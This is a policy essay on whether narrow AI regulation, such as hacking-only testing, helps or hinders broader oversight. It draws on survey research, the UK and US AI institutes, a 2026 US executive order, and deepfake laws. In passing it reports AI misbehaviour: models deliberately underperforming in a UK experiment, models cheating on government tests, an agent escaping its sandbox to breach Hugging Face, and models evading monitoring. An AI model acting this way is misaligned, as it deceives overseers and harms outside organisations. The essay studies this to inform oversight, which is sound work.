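Small measures can even raise support for large ones. Théodore Tallent, Malo Jan and Luis Sattelmayer asked more than 2,600 people in France about lowering the motorway speed limit to 110 km/h. According to Hertie School's *Symbolic measures boost support for ambitious climate action* (2026), 49 per cent supported the lower limit on its own, but 75 per cent did when ministers would also restrict their own travel. The travel restriction would barely reduce emissions, but it made the speed limit seem fairer because it addressed the complaint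 that elites escape the rules. A hacking office doesn't obviously address any complaint about a general regulator, so advocates shouldn't expect a similar increase in support.

Packaging measures together does not generally help either. In *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024) tested how 2,521 American adults responded to climate policy combined with other policies, including social justice measures that liberals favour. The combinations either made no difference to support or lowered it.

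### Small request first, or large request first

Psychologists have studied a similar problem since the 1960s, in experiments where people receive two requests in a row. In a 1966 study by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, only 17 per cent of householders in Palo Alto, California, agreed to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn when this was the first request. Among people whom a different researcher had asked about two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving, 76 per cent agreed. Even an earlier request to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful raised agreement to nearly half.

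Supporters of a narrow-first campaign would hope for this "foot-in-the-door" effect. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small favour start to see themselves as people who do such things. Werfel's account is almost the opposite: people who have done something small feel excused from doing more. Both reactions are plausible, and the work on values by Sparkman and colleagues suggests what might determine which one people have. A legislator who sees themselves as someone who takes AI danger seriously is more likely to support a second bill than one who thinks they have already dealt with AI.

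In 1975, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested making the larger request first. They asked students to spend two hours a week for at least two years counselling young offenders, and nobody agreed. They then asked the same students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Half agreed, compared with 17 per cent of students who heard only the zoo request. Cialdini attributed this "door-in-the-face" effect to reciprocity, because the person asking has made a concession and the other person feels obliged to make one in return.

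A campaign that asked for a general AI regulator and then settled for a hacking office would be using the second order. This might make the office easier to get, but the campaign would have to give up the regulator, since the technique works by dropping the larger request. The same people would also need to make both requests. The advantage disappeared when a different person asked for the zoo trip, so a radical group can't count on this effect to help a moderate ally.

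Both effects shrank as more researchers tested them. Arthur Beaman and colleagues reported in 1983 that nearly half of the foot-in-the-door studies showed no effect or the opposite one, and pooled estimates since then have mostly put the correlation between about 0.1 and 0.2. For door-in-the-face, Thomas Feeley and colleagues found in 2012 a correlation of about 0.13 with saying yes, roughly the difference between 44 and 56 per cent of people agreeing. The correlation with doing what they had agreed to was only about 0.05, which could be due to chance. Effects of this size could matter in a close vote, but they are too small to decide which campaign order is better. Lawmakers, unlike strangers approached on their doorsteps, also have staff and lobbyists who explain the other side's strategy.

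### Fear of extinction and fear of present harms

The main AI experiments test the opposite worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three surveys, run in 2024, of 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. Participants read five news headlines about existential risk, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. All groups then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later surveys, how likely and how serious each outcome would be.

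Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely throughout. The only sign of distraction was in the second survey, where ratings of the severity of immediate harms fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons, and it didn't recur in the larger third survey.

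The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study in support of a general rule that one worry about AI tends to reinforce another. But the narrow-first strategy depends on the reverse effect, that of concern about immediate harms on concern about existential risks, which could easily be different. A story about extinction may make AI as a whole seem more dangerous, while a story about deepfakes may make it seem like an ordinary problem that ordinary laws can fix. The three surveys could help test this, because people who read about immediate harms also rated existential risks. Hoes and Gilardi chart those ratings but focus their analysis on the original distraction claim. Their data are public, so checking the reverse effect would be easy.

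The result still wouldn't settle much about institutions, since being worried is different from wanting a regulator. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction messages haven't produced lasting public mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have practical experience and a stake in the answer. If they are right, narrow harms are a better way to win public attention, which would help with the first link in the chain. ControlAI's success in raising extinction with British lawmakers doesn't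 contradict this, because a private briefing for a politician is different from a message to the public.

In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, more than half of American voters supported a federal agency for AI, which suggests that a general body isn't unpopular in itself. But there seems to be no published poll that asks one random group about a narrow AI agency and another about a general one, or experiment that tests whether the narrow agency lowers support for the general one.

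Such an experiment would be easy to run. One group would consider a general AI agency alone, and another would first consider an office to deal with AI-aided hacking. A third would do the same as the second, but with a sentence saying that the office won't test for models acting on their own. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in support from 60 to 50 per cent, researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or roughly 1,200 in all.

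### From a questionnaire to a legislature

Survey experiments measure reactions within minutes, while a narrow-first campaign takes years. The crowding out in these experiments could fade within a day, or it could grow once politicians can point to a new agency whenever AI comes up. The closest evidence over time comes from *Do personal climate actions crowd out collective action and policy support*, which followed 2,778 Australians through annual surveys from 2021 to 2024. People who did more for the climate at home also supported climate policy more in the same year. But when someone's own actions increased, their support for policy in later years didn't reliably rise or fall. This is mildly reassuring, although the study concerns household habits and the researchers didn't assign anyone to change them.

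A survey also leaves out what a real institution does before people decide on a larger measure. Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy*, surveyed Swiss voters just before they narrowly rejected a climate law in June 2021. Voters who thought earlier climate subsidies had worked were more willing to accept higher carbon prices, and the link was especially strong among conservatives. People who already like climate policy may judge the earlier subsidies favorably, so the subsidies may not have caused their support for higher prices.

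The agency may change too. *Overcoming barriers for climate policy*, from the German climate research institute PIK, gives the example of the California Air Resources Board. Founded in the 1960s to deal with air quality, it built expertise and trust that later helped the state run a market in carbon emission permits. Respondents reading a paragraph about a hypothetical AI office can't take that kind of growth into account.

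Other differences make surveys likely to understate the problem. Respondents can easily back two measures, but a legislature has few days for debate, and a committee may handle only one large AI bill in a session. Opponents can offer the small bill to stop the large one. Public concern can also fade for reasons that no experiment varies, as it did around the 1963 test ban. The earlier worked example assumed that a stuck narrow body halves the chance of getting a general one by another route. A survey showing a drop in support from 70 to 55 per cent can't confirm or refute that figure, because a general agency could still pass after losing 15 points of public support, or fail to reach a vote even with its support intact.

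## Security-focused AI testing in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States have each run an AI testing office since 2023, and both governments have since removed the word "safety" from its name. Unlike the hypothetical offices in survey questions, these offices can lose staff and have to satisfy politicians. Both began with a wide remit that their governments later narrowed, so neither is a pure case of starting narrow. But they can still show whether work on loss of control continues under a narrower label.

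The United States began a purer trial of the narrow-first approach in June 2026, when President Trump ordered a system for testing AI for a single hazard, hacking. In July, an AI agent escaped from one company's test environment and broke into another company's systems, which gave the government an obvious reason to widen the tests.

### Britain: wide work under a narrow name

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, with an initial £100 million. Ministers wanted the country to build and use these models as well as make them safe, and they based the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. In June they chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. He had recently published an essay calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like" AI. By September the taskforce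 had become the Frontier AI Taskforce and was recruiting researchers to study the most dangerous things models could do.

Mahoney and Thelen would call this conversion, and it took about five months. The founding announcement was loosely worded, the new chair had strong views, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted something to show at an international summit on AI safety that November. Nobody first had to secure a narrower body to deal with hacking or deepfakes.

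At the summit the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The government tasked it with avoiding surprise from sudden advances in AI, and named four subjects for testing: abilities that people could misuse, effects on society, the security of the AI systems themselves, and loss of control. Avoiding surprise includes watching for dangers that nobody has listed, so the range of dangers the institute covered was close to that of a general institution. Its powers were very weak, because it was not a regulator and could test a model before release only if the company agreed.

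In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle promised protection from people who would use AI against Britain, a form of misuse, but also said the institute's work would not change.

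Research on loss of control grew, although the list of crimes alone suggested it would shrink. In April 2025 the institute published a set of 65 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself to other computers, for example by obtaining money, renting a server and stealing its own weights. In May it set out a research agenda for a new alignment team. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, with £15 million from the government, companies and charities. The fund reached £27 million after OpenAI and Microsoft joined in early 2026.

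One experiment from late 2025 shows how misuse testing can lead to work on misalignment. A team at the British institute trained several models, some of which deliberately did badly on dangerous tasks. A second team, which did not know which models these were, could not reliably identify them. Extra training on a correct example brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved honest models, so they too appeared to have been hiding abilities. Haas's idea of spillover predicts this kind of expansion even in an office that works only on misuse. The institute did not need that idea to justify the work, however, because loss of control had been on its list from the start.

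The British institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times its American counterpart's $10 million, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Three days before Kyle's announcement, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and neither Britain nor the United States signed the summit's declaration. The British government wanted American investment, so it had a reason to drop the word "safety", which annoyed the US administration, along with the work on bias that American conservatives disliked most. This makes it harder to conclude that the narrower name protected the broader work.

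The new name may well have helped the British institute, but no minister credited it, and nobody can know how the institute would have fared under its old name. Before the change, Sunak's government had already promised to keep the institute's funding at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade if the need continued. The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name, four months after the British one, and then did much worse. The name probably mattered less than a broad founding purpose, steady funding and researchers who wanted to do the work.

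Britain's institute therefore better supports the case for requesting a wide list of hazards with few powers than the case for requesting a narrow list. If the institute found clear signs that a model was pursuing its own aims, it could warn the company and ministers, but it could not stop the release. The Labour party promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but its government had not introduced a bill to do this by the end of 2025.

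### The American institute loses its leaders and its voice

The US AI Safety Institute also dates from November 2023. President Joe Biden's administration placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release.

Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the institute survived. That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biological risks and chemical weapons. No law defined the institute's mission, so Lutnick could change it without asking Congress. The same kind of flexibility had helped the CDC grow, but Lutnick used it to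 narrow the institute's focus.

Some wider work continued, and a White House plan in July 2025 gave CAISI a part in a research programme on controlling AI systems and understanding their inner workings. Later that year, CAISI staff described models that had cheated on its tests, for instance by looking up the answers to hacking exercises online. As in Britain, to measure hacking ability reliably, testers had to learn something about how models behave when nobody is directing them.

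The centre was also good at getting access. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined the testing agreements, and CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models (Tillipman 2026, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*).

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The authorisation would only set a ceiling, and Congress would still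 have to provide the money each year. For 2026 it provided up to $10 million.

A unanimous vote is good evidence that a small testing office is easy to support, but both chambers still have to pass the bill, so the vote is weaker evidence that the office is easy to establish. The members also postponed the hard question of how much to spend.

While the bill was pending, the government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. In June, about a week after Trump's order on hacking tests, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. By August, members of Congress were asking why the assessments had stopped.

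On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the government, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of a new era. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. CAISI was renamed again, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The House bill would instead call it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

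Whom the centre reports to matters more than its name. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, but if outsiders did not trust its findings, the centre would lose the kind of reputation that let Carpenter's bureau chiefs expand.

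| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First name, November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Name in late 2026 | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Hazards stressed since 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Public research on loss of control | Grew after the change of name | Little |
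| Power to stop a release | None | None |

By Lewis's definition, the American centre has not closed, because it has kept its place in government and some of its functions. But this kind of survival does little for the narrow-first strategy. The centre had two of the weaknesses that Lewis and others link to early closure, a tiny budget and no statutory basis, and they caused it to decline without closing.

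### How Executive Order 14409 works

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that was unusually good at hacking. According to Tom's Hardware, the company said the model could find thousands of critical software flaws and was too dangerous to release to the public. The Trump administration, which had promised to leave AI companies alone, began planning a review of such models.

The order met resistance even though the review was voluntary. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony in May, but cancelled it hours beforehand after phone calls from David Sacks, the president's former adviser on AI, and other technology leaders. They argued that the order would slow American companies in the race with China, and that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. One source told Lawfare that the order was "just something doomers wanted". As the candour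 objection predicts, opponents suspected that a measure about hacking was the first step towards much broader regulation.

Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. The government would get up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the draft. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets up the following process.

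1. Security agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and choose a threshold.
2. A company can ask whether a model it is developing crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides after consulting other officials. A model that crosses it is a "covered frontier model".
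3. The company can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure.
4. The company and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before criminals get something similar.

Companies don't have to take part. However, Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts, points out that the order does not require the NSA to wait for a company's request before designating a model. The order also gives companies no right to challenge a designation.

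The order measures only a model's hacking ability. If the threshold were a score of 80, a well-behaved model that scored 90 would be covered, but one that scored 60 would not, even if it often deceived its users or was brilliant at designing biological viruses. CAISI's list had included biological and chemical weapons, so the new system covers less than the office it partly displaced.

The 30 days come before a model goes to outsiders, so a model that a company uses only internally might never reach that stage. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order left agencies to define "covered frontier model" and provided no new money. It also describes a continuing shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to protection against outside threats such as cyberattacks.

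Under another clause, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This stops officials from using this section of the order to require licences, but not from using another law to hold a model back. The clause is therefore weaker than a ban on licensing, although people often describe it as one.

Critics disagreed about whether the order was a useful beginning. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks that it provides the basic structure of a workable system and fails only by leaving it voluntary. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it relies on broad presidential discretion and avoids the ordinary rulemaking process. Tillipman objects that the order gave the decisive judgement to the NSA, even though CAISI already had access agreements and experience.

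Tillipman's objection matters most for whether the tests will broaden. A standards office that tests for three hazards could add a fourth without changing its character. The NSA has good reasons to study hacking but few to study whether a chatbot deceives its developers. If Wilson was right that agencies prefer tasks like those they already do well, the NSA is unlikely to broaden the tests the order assigned to it.

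### Is it a licensing system already?

The government went beyond voluntary tests on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and its public version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable, and in practice it removed the models from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch.

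The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed this but gave no details. Fortune (2026) reported that only companies that might take part would see the framework. Smaller AI companies complained to Nolan (2026) about the secrecy, as reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework by 10 September. It remained unpublished in mid-October.

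The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licence, because the government sets the standard, decides who gets early access and tells companies when they may release a model. Adam Conner, who wrote it, says that experts across the political spectrum agree. Other coverage gives this view some support. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary licensing system that acts only after the fact, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

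But the Anthropic case may have had little to do with oversight. The administration was already in a long dispute with the company over military uses of its models. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer, the critic of new AI regulators, said the priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic". The delay to GPT-5.6 is better evidence for Conner's claim, because OpenAI waited even though the administration had no comparable quarrel with it. Two cases in one summer show that the government can hold back a model when it wants to, but not that it has a regular system for doing so.

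They also provide little support for starting narrow. The agencies had until 1 August to design the benchmark, so the restrictions in June came before the new testing process was due. The government imposed them under existing export law, in response to alarm about Mythos. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, blamed the confusion on a lack of preparation, including "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work". A well-staffed testing office might have made the intervention more orderly, but the government was able to act without one.

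Tillipman describes a slower way for the voluntary process to become compulsory. When buying AI, agencies could first favour companies that take part, then make participation a condition of the contract, which contractors would pass on to their suppliers. Federal rules for cloud computing developed this way. They began as guidance in 2011, soon became a practical requirement for selling to the government, and were written into law in 2022. That precedent suggests that voluntary security tests can become compulsory, but the change took 11 years and did not extend the rules beyond the security of cloud services.

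The unpublished framework could also affect Britain. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks whether it prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. Most of the companies that the British institute needs are American, so under such a rule the institute could lose much of its access even if its mandate stayed the same.

### An agent leaves its test environment

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for testing software) and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then warned that its own models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

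These incidents involved both hacking and loss of control, so they are the best available test of whether a hacking programme will broaden. Three features of the Hugging Face breach fell outside what the June order was designed for. The agent was still being tested, whereas the order's access period begins shortly before release to outside partners. The benchmark measures whether a model can break into a system, but not whether it will do so unasked. The order also directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, but this breach apparently had no human intruder.

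An office with a wide enough mandate could have taken responsibility for responding to the breach, as the well-prepared CDC did with the polio vaccine cases of 1955. But CAISI had only $10 million a year and had stopped publishing. The companies supplied much of what the public learned, including OpenAI's account of how several agents had coordinated during the breach.

The White House responded mainly through talks with companies. It held a meeting on the framework on 4 August, and SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) linked the discussion to models that seemed to have gone rogue. The order that called for the framework predates the incident, and the official who spoke to CBS said the framework was already final before the meeting. Its text is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials added anything about models acting on their own.

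On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to study the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

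Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord's controls cover what models can do more generally, not just hacking, so an auditor could in principle examine whether a company's agents stay in their sandboxes. But the companies would choose their auditors, and by November the administration had not said how it would check that the companies were keeping their promises. The signers added that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. People who want a law can hold the companies to that statement, but companies that want to postpone one can also use it. Tillipman similarly observed of the June order that agreeing to a voluntary system is the best argument against a compulsory one.

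Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its task is to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI, and also to protect Americans' interests. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that the president had not said what powers it would have. In November the White House said that Trump had also asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks. The report could recommend wider tests, but the request for it did not change anyone's mandate.

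### What Congress did with the incident

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, named the new danger more clearly than the White House did. In a letter to Clayton and the president's science adviser on 13 October, they said that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" of models escaping sandboxes, evading monitoring or doing other unexpected things. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they asked for CAISSI to have enough money and expertise to write standards quickly, and for both CAISSI and the national laboratories to be able to test models independently.

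The senators' letter is the clearest sign that the existing body helped the case for wider work. The senators had a new problem and wanted an existing office to deal with it, as Haas's theory would predict. But they did not ask for a new mandate. They requested testing for "serious national security risks", a phrase that could include a runaway agent or could limit the office to hacking and weapons.

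On 19 November, 26 members of the House announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. In their press release, they named "loss of control over advanced systems" alongside catastrophic misuse, and said that the July breach and Anthropic's warning had shown why Congress needed to act. Seven were Republicans, which is notable because their own president opposed regulation. A caucus is an informal group that cannot send a bill to the floor, and this one promised only "targeted" measures. But it gives advocates of wider oversight a list of legislators from both parties who have publicly called loss of control a problem.

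Several bills could address this concern. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a larger framework that would combine a permanent testing centre with rules on frontier model safety and limits on state AI laws. Conner also points to the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with dangerous models and the president's power over them. The House science committee's simpler bill could pass more easily, but Congress could then feel it had dealt with AI testing while postponing decisions about the size and scope of that testing.

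### Law, practice and talk

By early December 2026, no federal law or published order had expanded the hacking tests to cover loss of control. A presidential memorandum of 5 June required AI in national security agencies to be "steerable, and controllable", but it applies to systems those agencies adopt and predates the July breach.

| Change in 2026 | Kind | Reaches models acting on their own? | What mainly caused it |
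|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, June–July | Practice | Not as a stated aim | Mythos, and perhaps the feud with Anthropic |
| House committee's vote for a permanent centre, June | Proposed law | Unclear | The centre's existing work |
| Unpublished framework, August | Practice | Unknown | The June order |
| Accord with six companies, September | Voluntary promises | Possibly | Public alarm |
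| Super Intelligence Force, October | New body, no stated powers | Not as a stated aim | The president's wish to lead in AI |
| Cantwell–Rounds letter, October | Talk | Yes, as a reason for more testing | Escapes from sandboxes |
| House caucus, November | Talk | Yes, by name | The July breach |

The government gained more power over releases in practice, while concern about the dangers of misalignment led mostly to discussion. Both developments were mostly reactions to events. Mythos prompted the June order, and the escapes prompted the letter and the caucus.

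The testing centre had working agreements with the largest companies, which the order built on, and it gave legislators an existing body to fund. If its testers had found models cheating or leaving their sandboxes before July, and had been free to publish their findings, the director could have taken that evidence to Congress and asked for a wider mandate. The halt in publishing prevented this at a time when it might have worked.

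Six months is too short to conclude that the hacking tests will stay narrow. A body with a 50 per cent chance of widening its scope each year would have about a 71 per cent chance of showing no change after six months (the square root of 0.5). For a body with only a 3 per cent chance each year, the figure is 98.5 per cent. Seeing no change is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely under the pessimistic 3 per cent estimate as under the 50 per cent one.

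The July breach should have raised the chance of a change, but even urgent laws take longer than this. Congress took about eight months to pass a law after the sulfanilamide deaths of 1937, and about as long after the anthrax letters of 2001. At that pace, a law responding to the breach would pass in the spring of 2027. However, both laws followed deaths, and most of the sulfanilamide law, passed in 1938, was already written when the deaths occurred.

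## Deepfake laws and gene-synthesis screening

Congress had passed no law in response to the July breach by early December, but Britain's Parliament responded to a scandal over AI-made sexual images in about four months. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began getting its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. By the end of April 2026, Parliament had made it a crime to supply tools for this and had given ministers power to extend online safety law to more chatbots.

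Leahy hoped that a legal tool made for deepfakes would also work for far more dangerous AI. That requires regulators to have power over models as well as the images people make with them. Britain has moved some way towards giving them that power, but the main American deepfake law has not. Gene-synthesis screening, which checks orders for custom-made DNA, doesn't give regulators power over models either, but it could block one of the ways a misaligned model might kill people.

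### Forty-eight hours to remove a picture

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, and platforms had a year to prepare, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The Act covers intimate images shared without the consent of the person in them, including images made with AI.

The victim first sends the platform a request that identifies the image, states in good faith that it is nonconsensual and gives contact details. According to the National Law Review, the platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find known copies. If it does not, the victim can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The penalty is up to $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counted as one violation, a platform that ignored 1,000 requests could face up to about $53 million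 in penalties.

Enforcement began on 19 May 2026. The week before, the FTC (2026) had reminded 15 companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and X, of their duties. It then sent warnings to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude.

Those warnings show how little the removal duty has to do with AI models. In its template letter, the FTC (2026) told each company that it appeared to be breaking the law because it gave people no way to request the removal of images from its site. The FTC did not object to the image generator in the letter. Under this part of the Act, a company could keep selling software that makes fake nude images of strangers if it added a removal form and answered requests on time.

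The FTC was still inviting complaints in September (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026), and by early December it appeared not to have announced any lawsuit or fine under the Act. Six months is a short time for an enforcement agency, so the FTC may be preparing cases.

Criminal enforcement has moved faster. NCOSE, a campaign group, reports a first conviction in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*. In June the Justice Department seized websites that published forged nude images of women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Prosecutors can punish people and close sites without learning anything about how a model works.

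### The same model, inside and outside the law

The Grok episode tested a regulator with a wider mandate. After X launched an image-editing feature, its users made millions of sexualised images without consent, mostly of women and girls, as Harrison Dupré recounts in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026). Some showed children. Elon Musk, who controls X and Grok's developer, xAI, at first laughed at the pictures, and his companies took weeks to bring the problem under control.

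Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act of 2023, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that their users will encounter illegal content. If X has broken the law, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

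But people could also use Grok through a separate service, outside X. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act does not apply to a chatbot at all if three things are true:

- people can interact only with the chatbot, not with other users;
- it does not search multiple websites or databases to answer them;
- it cannot generate pornography.

Even when the Act applies to a chatbot, it does not cover everything the chatbot produces. It generally covers a picture made without searching the internet only if the picture is pornographic or users can share it with each other through the service. Ofcom could therefore investigate an illegal image that Grok made on X, but not the creation of the same image in Grok's standalone service. Ofcom could still consider whether xAI had proper age checks for pornography, but these would not stop adults from making illegal images.

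Ofcom's view of the model was also limited. It sent X legally binding requests for information, and in February and March its researchers tested Grok on X from accounts that Ofcom controlled, according to Ofcom's *Transparency notice*. Testing from such accounts shows how Grok responds to users' requests, but not which safeguards the developer considered and rejected or how the model behaves before release.

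By 14 October, nine months after the case began, Ofcom had still not issued a provisional finding. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that X had fixed a fault in its age checks and that the regulator would now focus on illegal content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that Grok was still making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

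The European Commission opened its own investigation of X on 26 January. The Commission is also examining whether X did enough to reduce harm from using Grok to choose which posts people see, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026). The inquiry therefore covers more than individual pictures, but it is still limited to what Grok does on one platform.

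### Britain writes a wider law

Ofcom publicly described the gap in its mandate over standalone chatbots and said that any change was a matter for the government and Parliament, rather than trying to stretch its powers to cover them. Ministers took this up. In March, Hanson and Levitt told the House of Lords in their *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that work with Ofcom had shown the Act applied unevenly to generative AI. This is close to the safer course suggested by the American figures on mission changes, in which an agency finds the limit of its powers while doing its job and lets legislators change it.

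Timing also helped, because a large crime bill was already before Parliament and the government could add its amendments to that. In early December 2025, before the scandal, the technology secretary had promised to look at the regulation of chatbots. As with American drug law in 1962, a public outcry gave new momentum to existing concerns.

The bill became law on 29 April 2026. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lists a 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images, similar to the American one, and several measures aimed at AI tools. One criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool that generates fake intimate images. Another bans AI models optimised to produce images of child sexual abuse, with up to five years in prison for anyone who possesses or supplies one.

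These offences come closer than the Take It Down Act to Leahy's idea of liability along the whole supply chain. But the UK government limited the offence on child abuse models to specialised ones. In a separate factsheet on child sexual abuse, it says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets offenders who adapt a model for this purpose. This limit is reasonable for a criminal law because a general-purpose developer may have no idea what a stranger has done with its model, but it also means the offence cannot be a precedent for holding the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for the model's dangers.

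The same law lets ministers permit suitable organisations to possess these illegal models in order to test what they can do. This removes a legal obstacle for testers but does not require any company to hand over a model.

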